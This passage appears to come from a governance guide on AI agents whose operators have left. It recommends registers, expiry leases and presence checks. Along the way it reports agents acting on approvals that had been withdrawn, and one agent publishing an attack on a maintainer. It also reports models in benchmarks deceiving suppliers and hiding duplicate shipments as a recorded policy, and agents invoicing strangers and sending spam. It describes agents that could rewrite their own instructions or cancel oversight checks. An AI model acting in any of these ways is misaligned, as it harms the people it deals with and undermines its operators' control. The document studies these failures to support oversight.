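Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. Two posts of about 1,000 words each, with obvious factual errors, appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But nobody can verify the anonymous operator's account, and outsiders have logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub. The operator could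 have sent it instructions at any point in the 59 hours.

The 59 hours are good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about the article itself. In a later interview, Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said the attack took only an hour or two of that stretch, and that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time but clearly not all of it. If the 20% possibility is true, the agent did what a person wanted, so the case has little to do with the operator's absence.

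Before the attack, an outsider could have noticed that the account worked through the night at regular intervals. This suggests that nobody was typing its messages, though somebody may still have been reading them. An outsider who wanted to complain would have had trouble finding the person responsible. Shambaugh had to ask everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

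### Permission that outlives its grounds

The operator who wrote "You respond, dont ask me" gave the agent a permission with no end date, without knowing what it would be responding to. Narrower permissions can go out of date too. Suppose the invoice firm's director approves a 900-euro payment on Monday for the agent to make on Friday. On Wednesday the supplier cancels the order, and the director withdraws the approval in the firm's accounting system. If the agent relies on its note from Monday, it will still pay on Friday, and the bank will report a successful payment.

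Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested how often agents do this. Five models each worked through 18 office-style tasks, in which the agent read some records, prepared a change and then made it. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner of the approval or of a related record altered something. In a third of the trials, the agent got no signal of the alteration. In another third, it received a factual notice along with the result of its preparation, and in the rest it had a tool for looking up the current status. Each task ran with two different alterations, giving 36 trials per model for each of the three setups.

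The table counts the trials in which the agent completed the task without valid permission, on a service that did not check for itself:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
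| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer trials because Anthropic's safety filter for cybersecurity blocked some of its requests.

The first column makes the agents look worse than they were. In 22 of the 36 trials without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so finishing the job was unauthorised by definition. In the other 14, it could have discovered the change by rereading a record. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without permission in 8 of those 14, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that it answered. Even when the agents could have discovered the change, every model acted on an outdated approval more often than not.

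A notice almost eliminated the problem for the three stronger models. It helped Qwen less, mostly because in 12 of its 15 failures Qwen had sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 trials, Sonnet in 12, and Qwen in none. Developers have since released newer versions of the GPT and Claude models, which may check more often.

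Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix bugs in a real program and publish the result. The release instructions named a command for checking whether the approval still held. After the approval was silently withdrawn, none of the agents using the three stronger models ran the command before first trying to publish. All 12 of their unauthorised attempts succeeded when the publishing service checked only the code, and all 12 failed when it also checked the approval at the moment of publication. In 11 of the 12 failed cases, the agent then published to a separate test location, as the instructions allowed, and in the other it stopped.

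The 18 office-style tasks were synthetic, and each ran only once per condition, so the counts in the table are not failure rates for agents in real offices. The underlying weakness does exist in products on sale. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for approval-system faults that the makers had since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something changed, such as when somebody rewrote a script that a user had approved running. Thirteen of the 17 concerned OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun.

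A success rate won't reveal that an agent has acted after its approval was withdrawn. In three customer-service tasks from an established benchmark, the official scorer gave full marks to changes that agents made after the customer's account had lost its approval, because it checked only whether the database ended up in the right state. Inside a firm, the first sign is an action dated after the withdrawal. The first sign outside is probably a supplier asking why the firm has paid for a cancelled order.

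A service that checks approvals at the moment of action would have stopped Friday's payment, because the director had withdrawn the approval on Wednesday. It would do much less for an agent whose owner has gone, because an approval stays valid until somebody withdraws it. The service can catch some cases by checking other information, such as whether the order is still open, but only if someone keeps that information up to date.

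### Instructions that change without anyone deciding to change them

On each run, an agent's software usually gives the model standing instructions, notes from earlier work and the recent conversation, all of which can change while nobody is watching.

MJ Rathbun's standing instructions were in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent could edit. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to update the file as it learns, so each edit becomes part of the instructions the agent follows when making the next one. Two lines in the published file, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", seem relevant to what the agent did to Shambaugh. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site, the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of these lines. They had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on, and assumed the instructions had drifted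 there.

That is only a guess. Shambaugh pointed out that several lines of the file contain spelling mistakes and sound human, including one that calls the agent a "scientific programming God". He thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the file and the agent added to it. The case is good evidence that nobody kept track of the instructions, but only weak evidence that the agent made itself hostile by rewriting them. The operator also switched the agent between models from several companies, so some of its behaviour may have changed with the model, as can happen when a provider redirects requests from a retired model to another.

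The file did include an instruction to inform the user of any change, but that safeguard works only if the agent follows it and the user reads the message. A dated copy of the instructions, kept where the agent can't write to it, would let anyone see later what had changed and when.

An agent can also lose instructions during compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation into a summary that may leave them out. Willison quotes a February 2026 report by Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Suppose the invoice firm's employee had typed on the first day that the agent must never pay a changed account number without a phone call. If the rule existed only in that conversation, a summary made in week three could omit it without an error message, and nobody would find out until a supplier's details changed.

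A new message can also displace an old instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that the company's earlier models sometimes treated a steering message as a new goal and lost sight of the original request or earlier limits. It says Astra keeps track of the whole task, but this claim comes from the product announcement. An absent operator sends no new messages, but the last one they sent before leaving may still shape the agent's work. For example, an employee who wrote "just get these paid today" before a holiday may have meant only one batch.

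Agents can also write themselves new rules. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated business in which Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers and wrote this down as a policy. An operator may see one hidden duplicate as a single bad decision, but once the agent has recorded it as a policy in its notes, later sessions can follow it without weighing it again.

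To outsiders, all of these failures look like a change in the agent's habits. A supplier might notice that the agent has stopped phoning to confirm new bank details, or that its emails have become curt. Suppliers have little reason to report the missing calls, since they get paid sooner without them.

### A simulated year with no help

Until recently, the best-known fault in long runs was that agents lost track of their task. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down. An agent would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or get stuck in a "meltdown" loop about something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's memory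 filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

The best current models hold up much better. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, describes a harder version of the test in *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may arrive late, and its instructions state that the company it works for will provide no help. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. The most successful models used their tools at a steady rate throughout the year.

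Planners should no longer assume that an agent left alone for months will become incoherent, at least if it runs on one of the leading models. But a steady agent may still behave badly. In the September 2026 tests, all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that suppliers had already agreed to, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. This probably didn't hurt their bank balances, which were all the benchmark scored.

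TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a version of the test in which competing agents could email management to report problems. Every report got the same automatic reply, which said that someone might or might not act on it, so the agents had something close to an absent overseer. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Nobody ran the same competition with a manager who answered, so we don't know whether Opus 5 would have behaved better.

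An owner who looks only at such an agent's results will see a profitable business. The first sign of trouble would be complaints or refund requests from the people it deals with, but in this case the agent itself was reading the mail.

### Money that goes out and brings nothing back

An agent can spend money from a bank account or card, and its model provider also charges for the text the model reads and writes. The provider's charges can rise quickly in a long session, because the software usually sends the model the whole record so far at each step. Providers measure text in tokens, which are typically a little shorter than a word. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, over 100 steps. Over 200 steps it reads about 20 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost. Compaction limits this growth,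 and providers often discount repeated text.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a real 24-hour run in which the company gave an agent a working phone app, $350 and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made 1,129 tool calls and read 320.7 million tokens, or about 284,000 per call, but earned nothing. Its cash fell by $99.50, but the company put the total loss at $447, so the remaining $347 or so was presumably model charges.

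In a larger trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with different models each received $300 and a computer for 72 hours. Together they earned nothing and spent about $360 on transactions and $2,800 on model charges. The model charges averaged about $133 per agent per day, which would reach $4,000 in a month if nobody stopped the agent. These charges made up nearly nine tenths of the spending and would not have appeared on the agents' cards. A firm that caps an agent's bank account should therefore also set a limit with the model provider.

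Almost all of the seven agents also chose to spend most of their time asleep. The one running on a model called Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Someone glancing at a dashboard could easily mistake a sleeping agent for one that has finished its work and is waiting for more.

The worst behaviour in that trial came from two agents. Email providers blocked the one running on Qwen 3.8 because it sent so many messages, so it switched to the payment company Stripe and invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices immediately, but some of the strangers might have paid if nobody had been watching. The other agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from Hacker News and sent them spam until one user complained in a public thread.

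Agents do not always spend freely. In late 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules, which included easy refunds and a ban on contacting strangers to make sales. All 15 businesses lost money, and the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to a loss of about $2,740 out of $15,000. The average loss per business was $89 for Astra, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini.

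Astra came first without selling anything. According to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 新智元, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Claude's businesses took 11 of the 12 orders but lost more money. A Claude business that printed funeral programmes had the largest loss, $503, and at that rate would have used up its $1,000 in a little over six days.

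The two companies' results differ partly because their agents had different rules. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as possible and gave them few limits, while Andon Labs banned the kind of spam that Bottleneck Labs' agents had sent. The companies also used different models. Both trials lasted less than four days, so we can't tell whether an agent that is losing money would eventually stop by itself. Both companies also stand to benefit from attention to their experiments, and Andon Labs runs a platform for autonomous businesses.

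Having a second agent supervise the first does not guarantee that it will avoid waste. In a version of Anthropic's Project Vend at the Wall Street Journal's offices, one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke after starting with $1,000. Journalists had tried to persuade it to give away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). So people caused much of the damage, and the supervising agent failed to prevent it.

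A business can also look very different depending on when someone checks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) judged an agent-run café in Stockholm a success after two weeks. When a reporter visited the same company's agent-run shop in San Francisco that September, it had no customers and, according to Slashdot's summary, was losing money fast. Anyone walking past could have seen that the shop was empty. The invoice agent's work isn't visible in this way, so the first outside sign of its spending will be a bill or a declined card.

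### Faults that absence causes, and faults it only prolongs

If a fault would have started even with an attentive operator, the operator's absence only lets it run for longer. Bottleneck Labs' agent sent its false invoices while the company was running the trial. Model charges can also start to build up faster, or an agent can start sending deceptive emails to suppliers, under anyone's supervision. Spending caps and quicker checks limit the harm from these faults.

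Other faults happen only when the operator is absent. Suppose the employee who ran the invoice agent leaves in March. In April the firm switches to a different cleaning company, but nobody closes the old purchase order. The old company keeps sending monthly invoices that match the order, so the agent pays them. The model has made no mistake, and every automatic check passes. The employee would have closed the order, and nobody else knows that the agent is relying on it. A better model would help only if it questioned an invoice that seemed valid.

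Some failures are only partly due to inattention. An attentive operator might not have stopped MJ Rathbun from drafting its attack, but could have read the draft before it was published and could certainly have taken it down afterwards. Similarly, an agent may make its first unwise edit to its own instructions even under supervision, but a dozen can accumulate only if nobody reads the file.

Santos-Grueiro's comparison between giving an agent no signal and giving it a notice comes closest to measuring what a present owner adds. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol that something had changed cut its unauthorised completions from 25 to 1. In an office, a notice like that often comes from a colleague who happens to know. But the experiment changed only what the agent was told, and a real owner also does much else, such as reading complaints and questioning odd payments.

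None of the agents in these studies was an orphan. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs set theirs up, recorded what they did and ended the trials. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year without help, but during that year no domain lapses and the agent's model doesn't reach its retirement date. MJ Rathbun had an operator who replied to it. Counting ownerless agents would not fill this gap in the evidence, because a count wouldn't show how they behave.

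The known cases are also a biased sample. MJ Rathbun became famous because it attacked someone who had the time and skill to investigate and a blog where he could publish his findings. An agent that spends two years paying a cleaning company its firm no longer uses would attract no such attention. Quiet faults are therefore probably more common among orphaned agents than the published cases suggest, though nobody has the data to say by how much. A firm that discovers an orphaned agent of its own should first stop it from spending money, then copy its logs, notes and instructions before anyone deletes them.

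## Assigning an owner and a successor

To avoid discovering orphaned agents by accident, a firm can keep a register of its agents that names who answers for each one and who takes over if that person leaves. The invoice firm had no register, so no one had been named to take over.

### Setting up a register

The firm can start a register in four steps:

1. List every agent, including dormant ones. Bills from model providers and hosting companies will reveal some, and the yearly audit of keys and bank authorisations will reveal others. Ask the staff too, because an agent that runs on somebody's laptop under their own login may not show up in the firm's accounts.
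2. Name an owner and a deputy for each agent, and make sure both have agreed. The owner needs the authority to shut the agent down. The deputy needs to be able to do it today, without asking the owner for a password.
3. Record what the agent is for, what it can do and how to stop it. Describe the purpose precisely enough that a stranger could tell when it no longer applies. Have the deputy follow the stopping instructions once while the owner is there to help.
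4. Set a date on which the entry lapses unless the owner confirms that the firm still needs the agent.

The invoice agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that match our orders, until the new accounting system takes over |
| Operator | The employee who set it up |
| Owner | The director |
| Deputy | The office manager |
| Permissions | Pay up to 6,000 euros a day from the current account; read and send email; edit supplier records |
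| To stop it | Withdraw the payment authorisation in online banking, then cancel the hourly schedule; the office manager last practised this on 2 November |
| Lapses | 1 February 2027 |

The director is the owner because the employee, whose work the agent saves, has a reason not to ask whether it should continue.

The agent's bank authorisation should end on the date in the spreadsheet, because recording a date doesn't stop the agent. This makes the authorisation a lease, a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. If the bank doesn't offer authorisations with an end date, somebody other than the owner needs a calendar reminder to withdraw the authorisation.

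The firm should also keep a copy of the register outside any registry product it buys. Microsoft, for example, is replacing the programming interface of its agent registry, and customers will have to re-register any agents they registered through the old one.

Most surveys on how many agents have no owner come from companies that sell account-management software, and a high count helps their sales. Before relying on such a survey, a planner should find out who answered it and what it counted as an agent. The firm will learn more about its own risk by listing its agents and their owners.

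### What happens when a sponsor leaves

Microsoft has built a version of this arrangement into Entra, its system for controlling who can log in to what. An agent can have its own Entra account, called an agent identity. Microsoft calls the person who answers for an agent's purpose its sponsor, and uses "owner" for a technical administrator who looks after its settings and credentials. An agent identity needs at least one sponsor when it is created, but owners are optional. If a person creates one through an application and names no sponsor, that person becomes the sponsor. The invoice firm's employee got the job in much the same way, except that Entra records the assignment.

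A sponsor can disable an agent, but only a technical owner or an administrator can switch it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This is a good division of powers for a small firm to copy, because it lets someone with little technical knowledge safely stop an agent that worries them.

Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, so someone is always accountable for the agent. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the transfer happens silently unless the customer has set up notifications. The agent keeps all its permissions, and without a notification the manager doesn't know about the new responsibility. The agent may then be as unwatched as an orphaned one, even though it has always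 had a sponsor.

The documentation is also unclear about how automatic the transfer is. On another page, Microsoft lists "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" among the tasks an administrator can add to a workflow for people who change jobs or leave. The other two tasks email the manager and any co-sponsors. A customer can find out by making a test account the sponsor of a harmless agent, putting the account through the normal leaving process, and checking who becomes the sponsor and whether anyone gets a message.

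Microsoft also lets a group be a sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's powers. If one member resigns, the agent still has a sponsor, but each member may assume that another is looking after it. The invoice firm would do better to name one person as owner, even if several people read the agent's alerts.

Entra also lets an administrator bundle an agent's permissions into an "access package" that expires. As the expiry date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension, which may need someone else's approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access. This is the right default for an absent sponsor, but it covers only permissions granted through a package. Permissions assigned directly to an agent have no expiry date and no approval step, according to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*.

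An agent's access can expire without anyone having to ask whether the agent should still exist. In May 2026, a customer asked Microsoft about making people periodically confirm that they still used their agents. Microsoft (2026) replied that organisations could require such reviews but had to handle them manually. By November, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* listed a preview feature with regular reconfirmation, a minimum number of sponsors and grace periods.

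### Personnel events and expiry dates

Passing an agent to a manager when its sponsor resigns depends on a personnel event, which somebody has to enter in the firm's staff records. An expiry date needs no event. The two catch different kinds of absence:

| What happens | Personnel event | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| The owner resigns | Caught at once, if the process works | Caught at the next renewal |
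| The owner changes teams | Caught only if the staff records show the move | Caught at the next renewal |
| The project ends but the owner stays | Missed | Caught at the next renewal |
| The owner forgets about the agent | Missed | Caught at the next renewal, by a reminder or a lapse |
| The owner renews without looking | Missed | Missed, unless renewal requires evidence |

An expiry date covers more cases but works more slowly. If an owner loses interest at a random moment, the agent will run for half the renewal period on average before it comes up for renewal. With a 90-day period, that is 45 days, in which the invoice agent would pay out about 180,000 euros. The firm would owe most of that money anyway, but nobody would be accountable for the payments. A 30-day period cuts the average to 15 days and 60,000 euros.

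If the firm had 20 agents and a proper renewal took 15 minutes, renewing every 90 days would take about 20 hours of work a year, and renewing every 30 days about 61. The firm can save most of that time by varying the period. An agent that only summarises trade news could run for a year between renewals, while one that moves money should need renewing every month or quarter.

A personnel event is enough by itself if the agent will stop when the firm closes the person's account, for example because it uses their login, and if stopping is harmless. Stopping could do harm if the agent is halfway through a batch of payments. A personnel event is also enough for a job that will finish in a few days, since a project is unlikely to be cancelled and forgotten in that time.

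A sole trader or volunteer project has to rely on an expiry date alone, because nobody there keeps staff records. The deputy could be an accountant or a relative who knows where to find the stopping instructions. For an agent that spends a company's money for months, the firm needs both an expiry date and a trigger based on staff records. It should also use presence checks between renewals, which are requests that a person must answer to show that someone is still in charge.

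Entra's preview features include a third trigger, inactivity. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This helps clear out unused agents, whose credentials a thief could still steal. But the policy tracks the agent's activity, not the sponsor's. The invoice agent runs every hour, so it would never trigger the policy, however long its sponsor had been gone.

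### How renewals become rubber stamps

Asking an owner to renew an agent can cause the same approval fatigue as asking a coding agent's user for permission. Renewals are rarer, so they may get more attention, but an owner also has a stronger reason to say yes. Suppliers will complain within days if the director lets the invoice agent lapse by mistake, while nobody may complain if the director renews an agent that the firm no longer needs.

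The renewal process can make careless approvals more likely. If all 20 renewals fall due on 31 December, the director will probably approve them in one sitting. A reminder with a "renew" button lets someone renew an agent they don't remember. Adding a second approver may achieve little if the director and the approver each rely on the other to check.

A renewal is more useful if the owner has to look up the answers. The form could require the date of the agent's last useful action, the name of someone who would notice if it stopped, and the date on which the deputy last tested the stopping instructions. For the invoice agent, the owner could also have to check whether every open order still belongs to a current supplier, and this check would have revealed the old cleaning company's open order.

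The firm can also count how often owners let an agent lapse. If each of its 20 agents has a one in ten chance of becoming unnecessary in a given year, the firm should retire about two a year. The chance that none becomes unnecessary is 12% over one year but only 1.5% over two. If the owners have renewed every agent for two years, they probably aren't considering whether each one is still needed.

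When an owner can't say what an agent is for, extending it for a week or two is safer than renewing it just in case, because the extension gives somebody time to find out without putting off the question for another quarter.

### Rules for bots whose operators have gone

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia run bots, programs that edit pages automatically. Most are much simpler than AI agents, but their operators also become inactive. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, already required most of what a register would record. A bot needed approval for each task, and its public page had to identify the operator, describe the task and state whether it ran continuously or at intervals. Operators had to repair any damage their bots caused. They also had to answer questions promptly or make sure others were willing and able to do so, which amounts to having a deputy.

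The rule on absent operators is weak. A bot loses its approval only when both it and its operator have been inactive for two years, and then only after a week's notice. Like Microsoft's inactivity policy, the rule removes only unused permissions, so a bot that edits every day keeps its approval even if its operator left ten years ago.

Wikipedia can tolerate this better than the invoice firm could, because its bots work in public. Anyone can see a bad edit and contact the operator. If the operator doesn't reply and the bot is still causing trouble, many bots can be stopped with a button on their page, and an administrator can block the others. Editors can also usually reverse a bad edit, which is harder to do with a payment. A supplier who notices something odd about the invoice agent has no stop button, so the firm should at least put a person's phone number in every email the agent sends.

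Bots with administrator rights can do more damage, so the policy also takes those rights away as soon as the administrator who runs the bot loses theirs, unless that person stepped down voluntarily and without controversy. A firm that copied this exception would miss many abandoned agents, since employees who leave on good terms leave agents behind too.

Human administrators on Wikipedia face a stricter test than bots. According to its inactive administrators page, they can lose their powers after one year without edits or logged actions. Since January 2023, they can also lose them for making fewer than 100 edits in five years. Under the one-year rule alone, an administrator could keep the powers indefinitely by making one edit a year, much as an owner could keep an agent running with one click a quarter.

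### Adopting an abandoned tool

The Wikimedia projects, which include Wikipedia, also host small programs that volunteers write to help editors, on a service called Toolforge. Wikitech's *Toolforge/Abandoned tool policy* lets a new volunteer take over a tool if the tool has been offline for 14 days or its maintainers have been inactive on every Wikimedia project for 28 days. A tool that still works can therefore count as abandoned, which the bot policy doesn't allow. The newcomer has to notify the old maintainers on their discussion pages and, where possible, by email. If nobody objects within 14 days, the newcomer gets access.

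The newcomer first becomes a maintainer alongside the old ones. To remove them, the newcomer must keep the tool working for at least 90 days, find a second active maintainer, publish the source code and write basic installation instructions. The old maintainers then get another notice and have 30 days to object. By contrast, Dominic Tarr kept no access to event-stream after handing it over.

Obvious secrets such as passwords should be removed from the tool's files before the new person gets access. If any secrets are left in, a committee of volunteers has to warn the communities that rely on those credentials. A firm should likewise replace an agent's keys when the agent changes owners, because the former owner may still have copies.

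The waiting periods suit volunteers, who may be on holiday and whose work belongs to them. The invoice firm needn't wait, because the agent acts in the firm's name and with the firm's money. The director should take over the agent on the day the employee leaves and make any inquiries after that.

Wikimedia's developers still see a need for planning, even though abandoned bots can be adopted. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the projects' task tracker, they described a bot called ogrebot that had only one maintainer and broke when the databases it used changed. Others then had to decide whether to copy it, rewrite it or give it up. One participant pointed out that the adoption policy gives a newcomer technical access but no understanding of the code. That understanding is much easier to pass on while the old maintainer is still around.

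Potential successors also have to know that a tool needs a new maintainer. In another Wikimedia Phabricator thread, volunteers asked for a list of abandoned tools. One gave the example of a maintainer who was too busy to continue and would have been happy to hand over his tool, but needed someone to put him in touch with a successor.

A careful departure can also cause trouble. When a maintainer known as Fastily retired from Wikipedia, his tools and bot tasks were switched off and his code was archived. Nothing was left running without an owner, but people still depended on the work, and someone soon filed *Adoption request for ftools* on Wikimedia Phabricator. A deputy named in advance could have decided with him which tools to keep.

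### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to stop them and being aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support those people, and to monitor how the systems work. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

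The invoice agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, so these articles wouldn't apply to it. Where they do apply, the duty to assign oversight falls on the organisation and doesn't end when the assigned person resigns. Article 26 sets no procedure for succession, so an organisation that wants to comply continuously has to write its own. A register entry that names a deputy would be a sensible start, but the deputy also needs the training and authority to step in.

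Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance and make people meaningfully accountable for the agent.

### When nobody can trace the owner

As long as the invoice firm exists, its agent has a legal owner, even if no employee is responsible for it. The law is less settled when nobody can tell who owns an agent. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers stories, emails subscribers and collects their payments. It would keep running even if the record of its ownership disappeared. Fagan worries particularly about tax, because a service with no identifiable owner could avoid paying it and undercut competitors that do.

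If someone can trace an agent to its creator, Fagan recommends accession, the rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. A calf, for example, belongs to the owner of the cow. In Fagan's hypothetical, a company's software discovers some unpatented inventions and, without instructions, creates a separate business to exploit them. Fagan argues that the company owns this new agent because everything the agent does depends on what the company built, though the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created unprompted. A court could also hold the company responsible for harm it couldn't have foreseen. Fagan concedes that such an agent fits none of the established examples neatly, since it can operate far from its creator and look nothing like the original.

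If the creator can't be traced, Fagan would assign ownership according to where the software runs. Software on a server that only one person or organisation uses would belong to that user. On a large cloud provider's shared computers, it would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If an agent isn't worth taking, or does harm, a government or charity could pay a bounty to whoever captures it.

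A first-possession rule would quickly give an abandoned agent a new owner. But it would need a reliable way to establish that the previous owner had gone, or it would reward a stranger for breaking into the account of someone in hospital. Toolforge's notices and waiting periods deal with the same problem on a small scale.

An agent might also end up running a company with no people in it. American corporations need human directors, but limited liability companies are more flexible. Under a model law that Fagan discusses, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 days without members, though Fagan argues that its founders may be able to opt out. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period set in the company's agreement. It is uncertain whether a court would let a company without members continue for years.

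### Agents that nobody can switch off

These remedies all assume that someone can take control of the agent. That may be impossible on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of independent computers so that no single party can alter or stop it. An agent there can hold its own digital money and pay for its own computing. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that running out of money does not end such an agent permanently, because anyone can revive it by sending more. They cite Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents have their own wallets and create successor agents. If the owner dies or loses the keys, nothing on the blockchain records the change.

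Hu and Fangting explore the problem through a fictional draft technical standard, ERC-42424, dated February 2035. It requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and lets the owner name an heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

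They then attacked their own design, using language models to help play both attacker and defender. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Someone could also hide a real death and keep the agent's earnings. Worst of all, an heir to a valuable agent would profit from the owner's murder. Requiring more witnesses and giving the owner time to object would help, but each fix brings back the registrars and courts that blockchains were meant to avoid.

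Hu and Fangting think the standard fails for two reasons. First, an agent could buy false identity documents, hire people to pass the identity checks and name the resulting fictional human as its heir. The agent would then inherit itself, although the records would show a human owner. Second, nobody can force an agent on an open blockchain to follow the standard. Their argument is a thought experiment, so it gives no evidence of how likely any of this is.

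One of the attacks could work on an ordinary firm today. If the office manager takes over the invoice agent whenever an email says that the director has left, a fraudster can trigger the handover by sending that email. The firm should confirm a change of owner by phone or in person, as it would a supplier's new bank details. Hu and Fangting also ask whether an heir may refuse an agent, and what happens to one that nobody will accept. The firm can settle both questions in advance by getting the deputy's agreement and deciding that the agent will be shut down if no one will take it.

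Hu and Fangting suggest that outside services restrict an agent that is already beyond anyone's control. Websites can stop listing it, data services can refuse to serve it, and the companies that issue stablecoins, digital money tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze its funds. These measures may only slow it down. It is much easier to keep the agent's money in a bank account in the firm's name, where the bank can block payments even if nobody at the firm can find the agent.

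## Building a check that someone is still there

The register's expiry dates will eventually stop an agent whose owner has gone, but with a 90-day renewal period this takes 45 days on average. A weekly presence check can reveal the absence much sooner. Railways have long used such checks because a train can keep going after its driver has collapsed or fallen asleep. Their accident reports describe several ways a check can pass when nobody is really in charge.

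### How a dead man's switch works

A dead man's switch acts when an expected human signal fails to arrive. At the invoice firm it could work like this:

1. Every Monday at nine, a small program sends the employee a presence check. The expected signal is an answer.
2. The program starts a timer and sends a reminder on Tuesday.
3. The employee has a grace period of two days. An answer within that time stops the timer until the following Monday.
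4. If there is no answer by nine on Wednesday, the program acts, for example by suspending the agent's payments.

The program that runs the check should be somewhere the agent can't change it. The agent MJ Rathbun set up its own scheduled reminders, and an agent with that much freedom could also cancel a check or answer it itself.

The program can also crash, in which case no check goes out and the agent carries on paying. A lease avoids this. Suppose each answer renews a bank authorisation that would otherwise end nine days later. If the program crashes, the authorisation isn't renewed, and the payments stop when it ends.

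Engineers use a similar mechanism, the watchdog timer, to check machines. A program has to signal the watchdog at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the signals stop and the watchdog usually restarts it. A watchdog for the invoice agent would detect a missed hourly run, but the agent would send all the signals itself, so it would still pass even if its operator had left years ago.

The two mechanisms can also interfere with each other. If the dead man's switch only stops the agent's software, the watchdog may restart it a minute later. The switch should instead withdraw the agent's permission to pay, which a restart won't restore.

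### The pedal at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a train carrying 47 passengers and two crew left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's safety investigation report, *Waterfall*, the driver probably collapsed soon afterwards with the controls at full power. The train reached about 117 km/h and overturned on a curve, killing him and six passengers.

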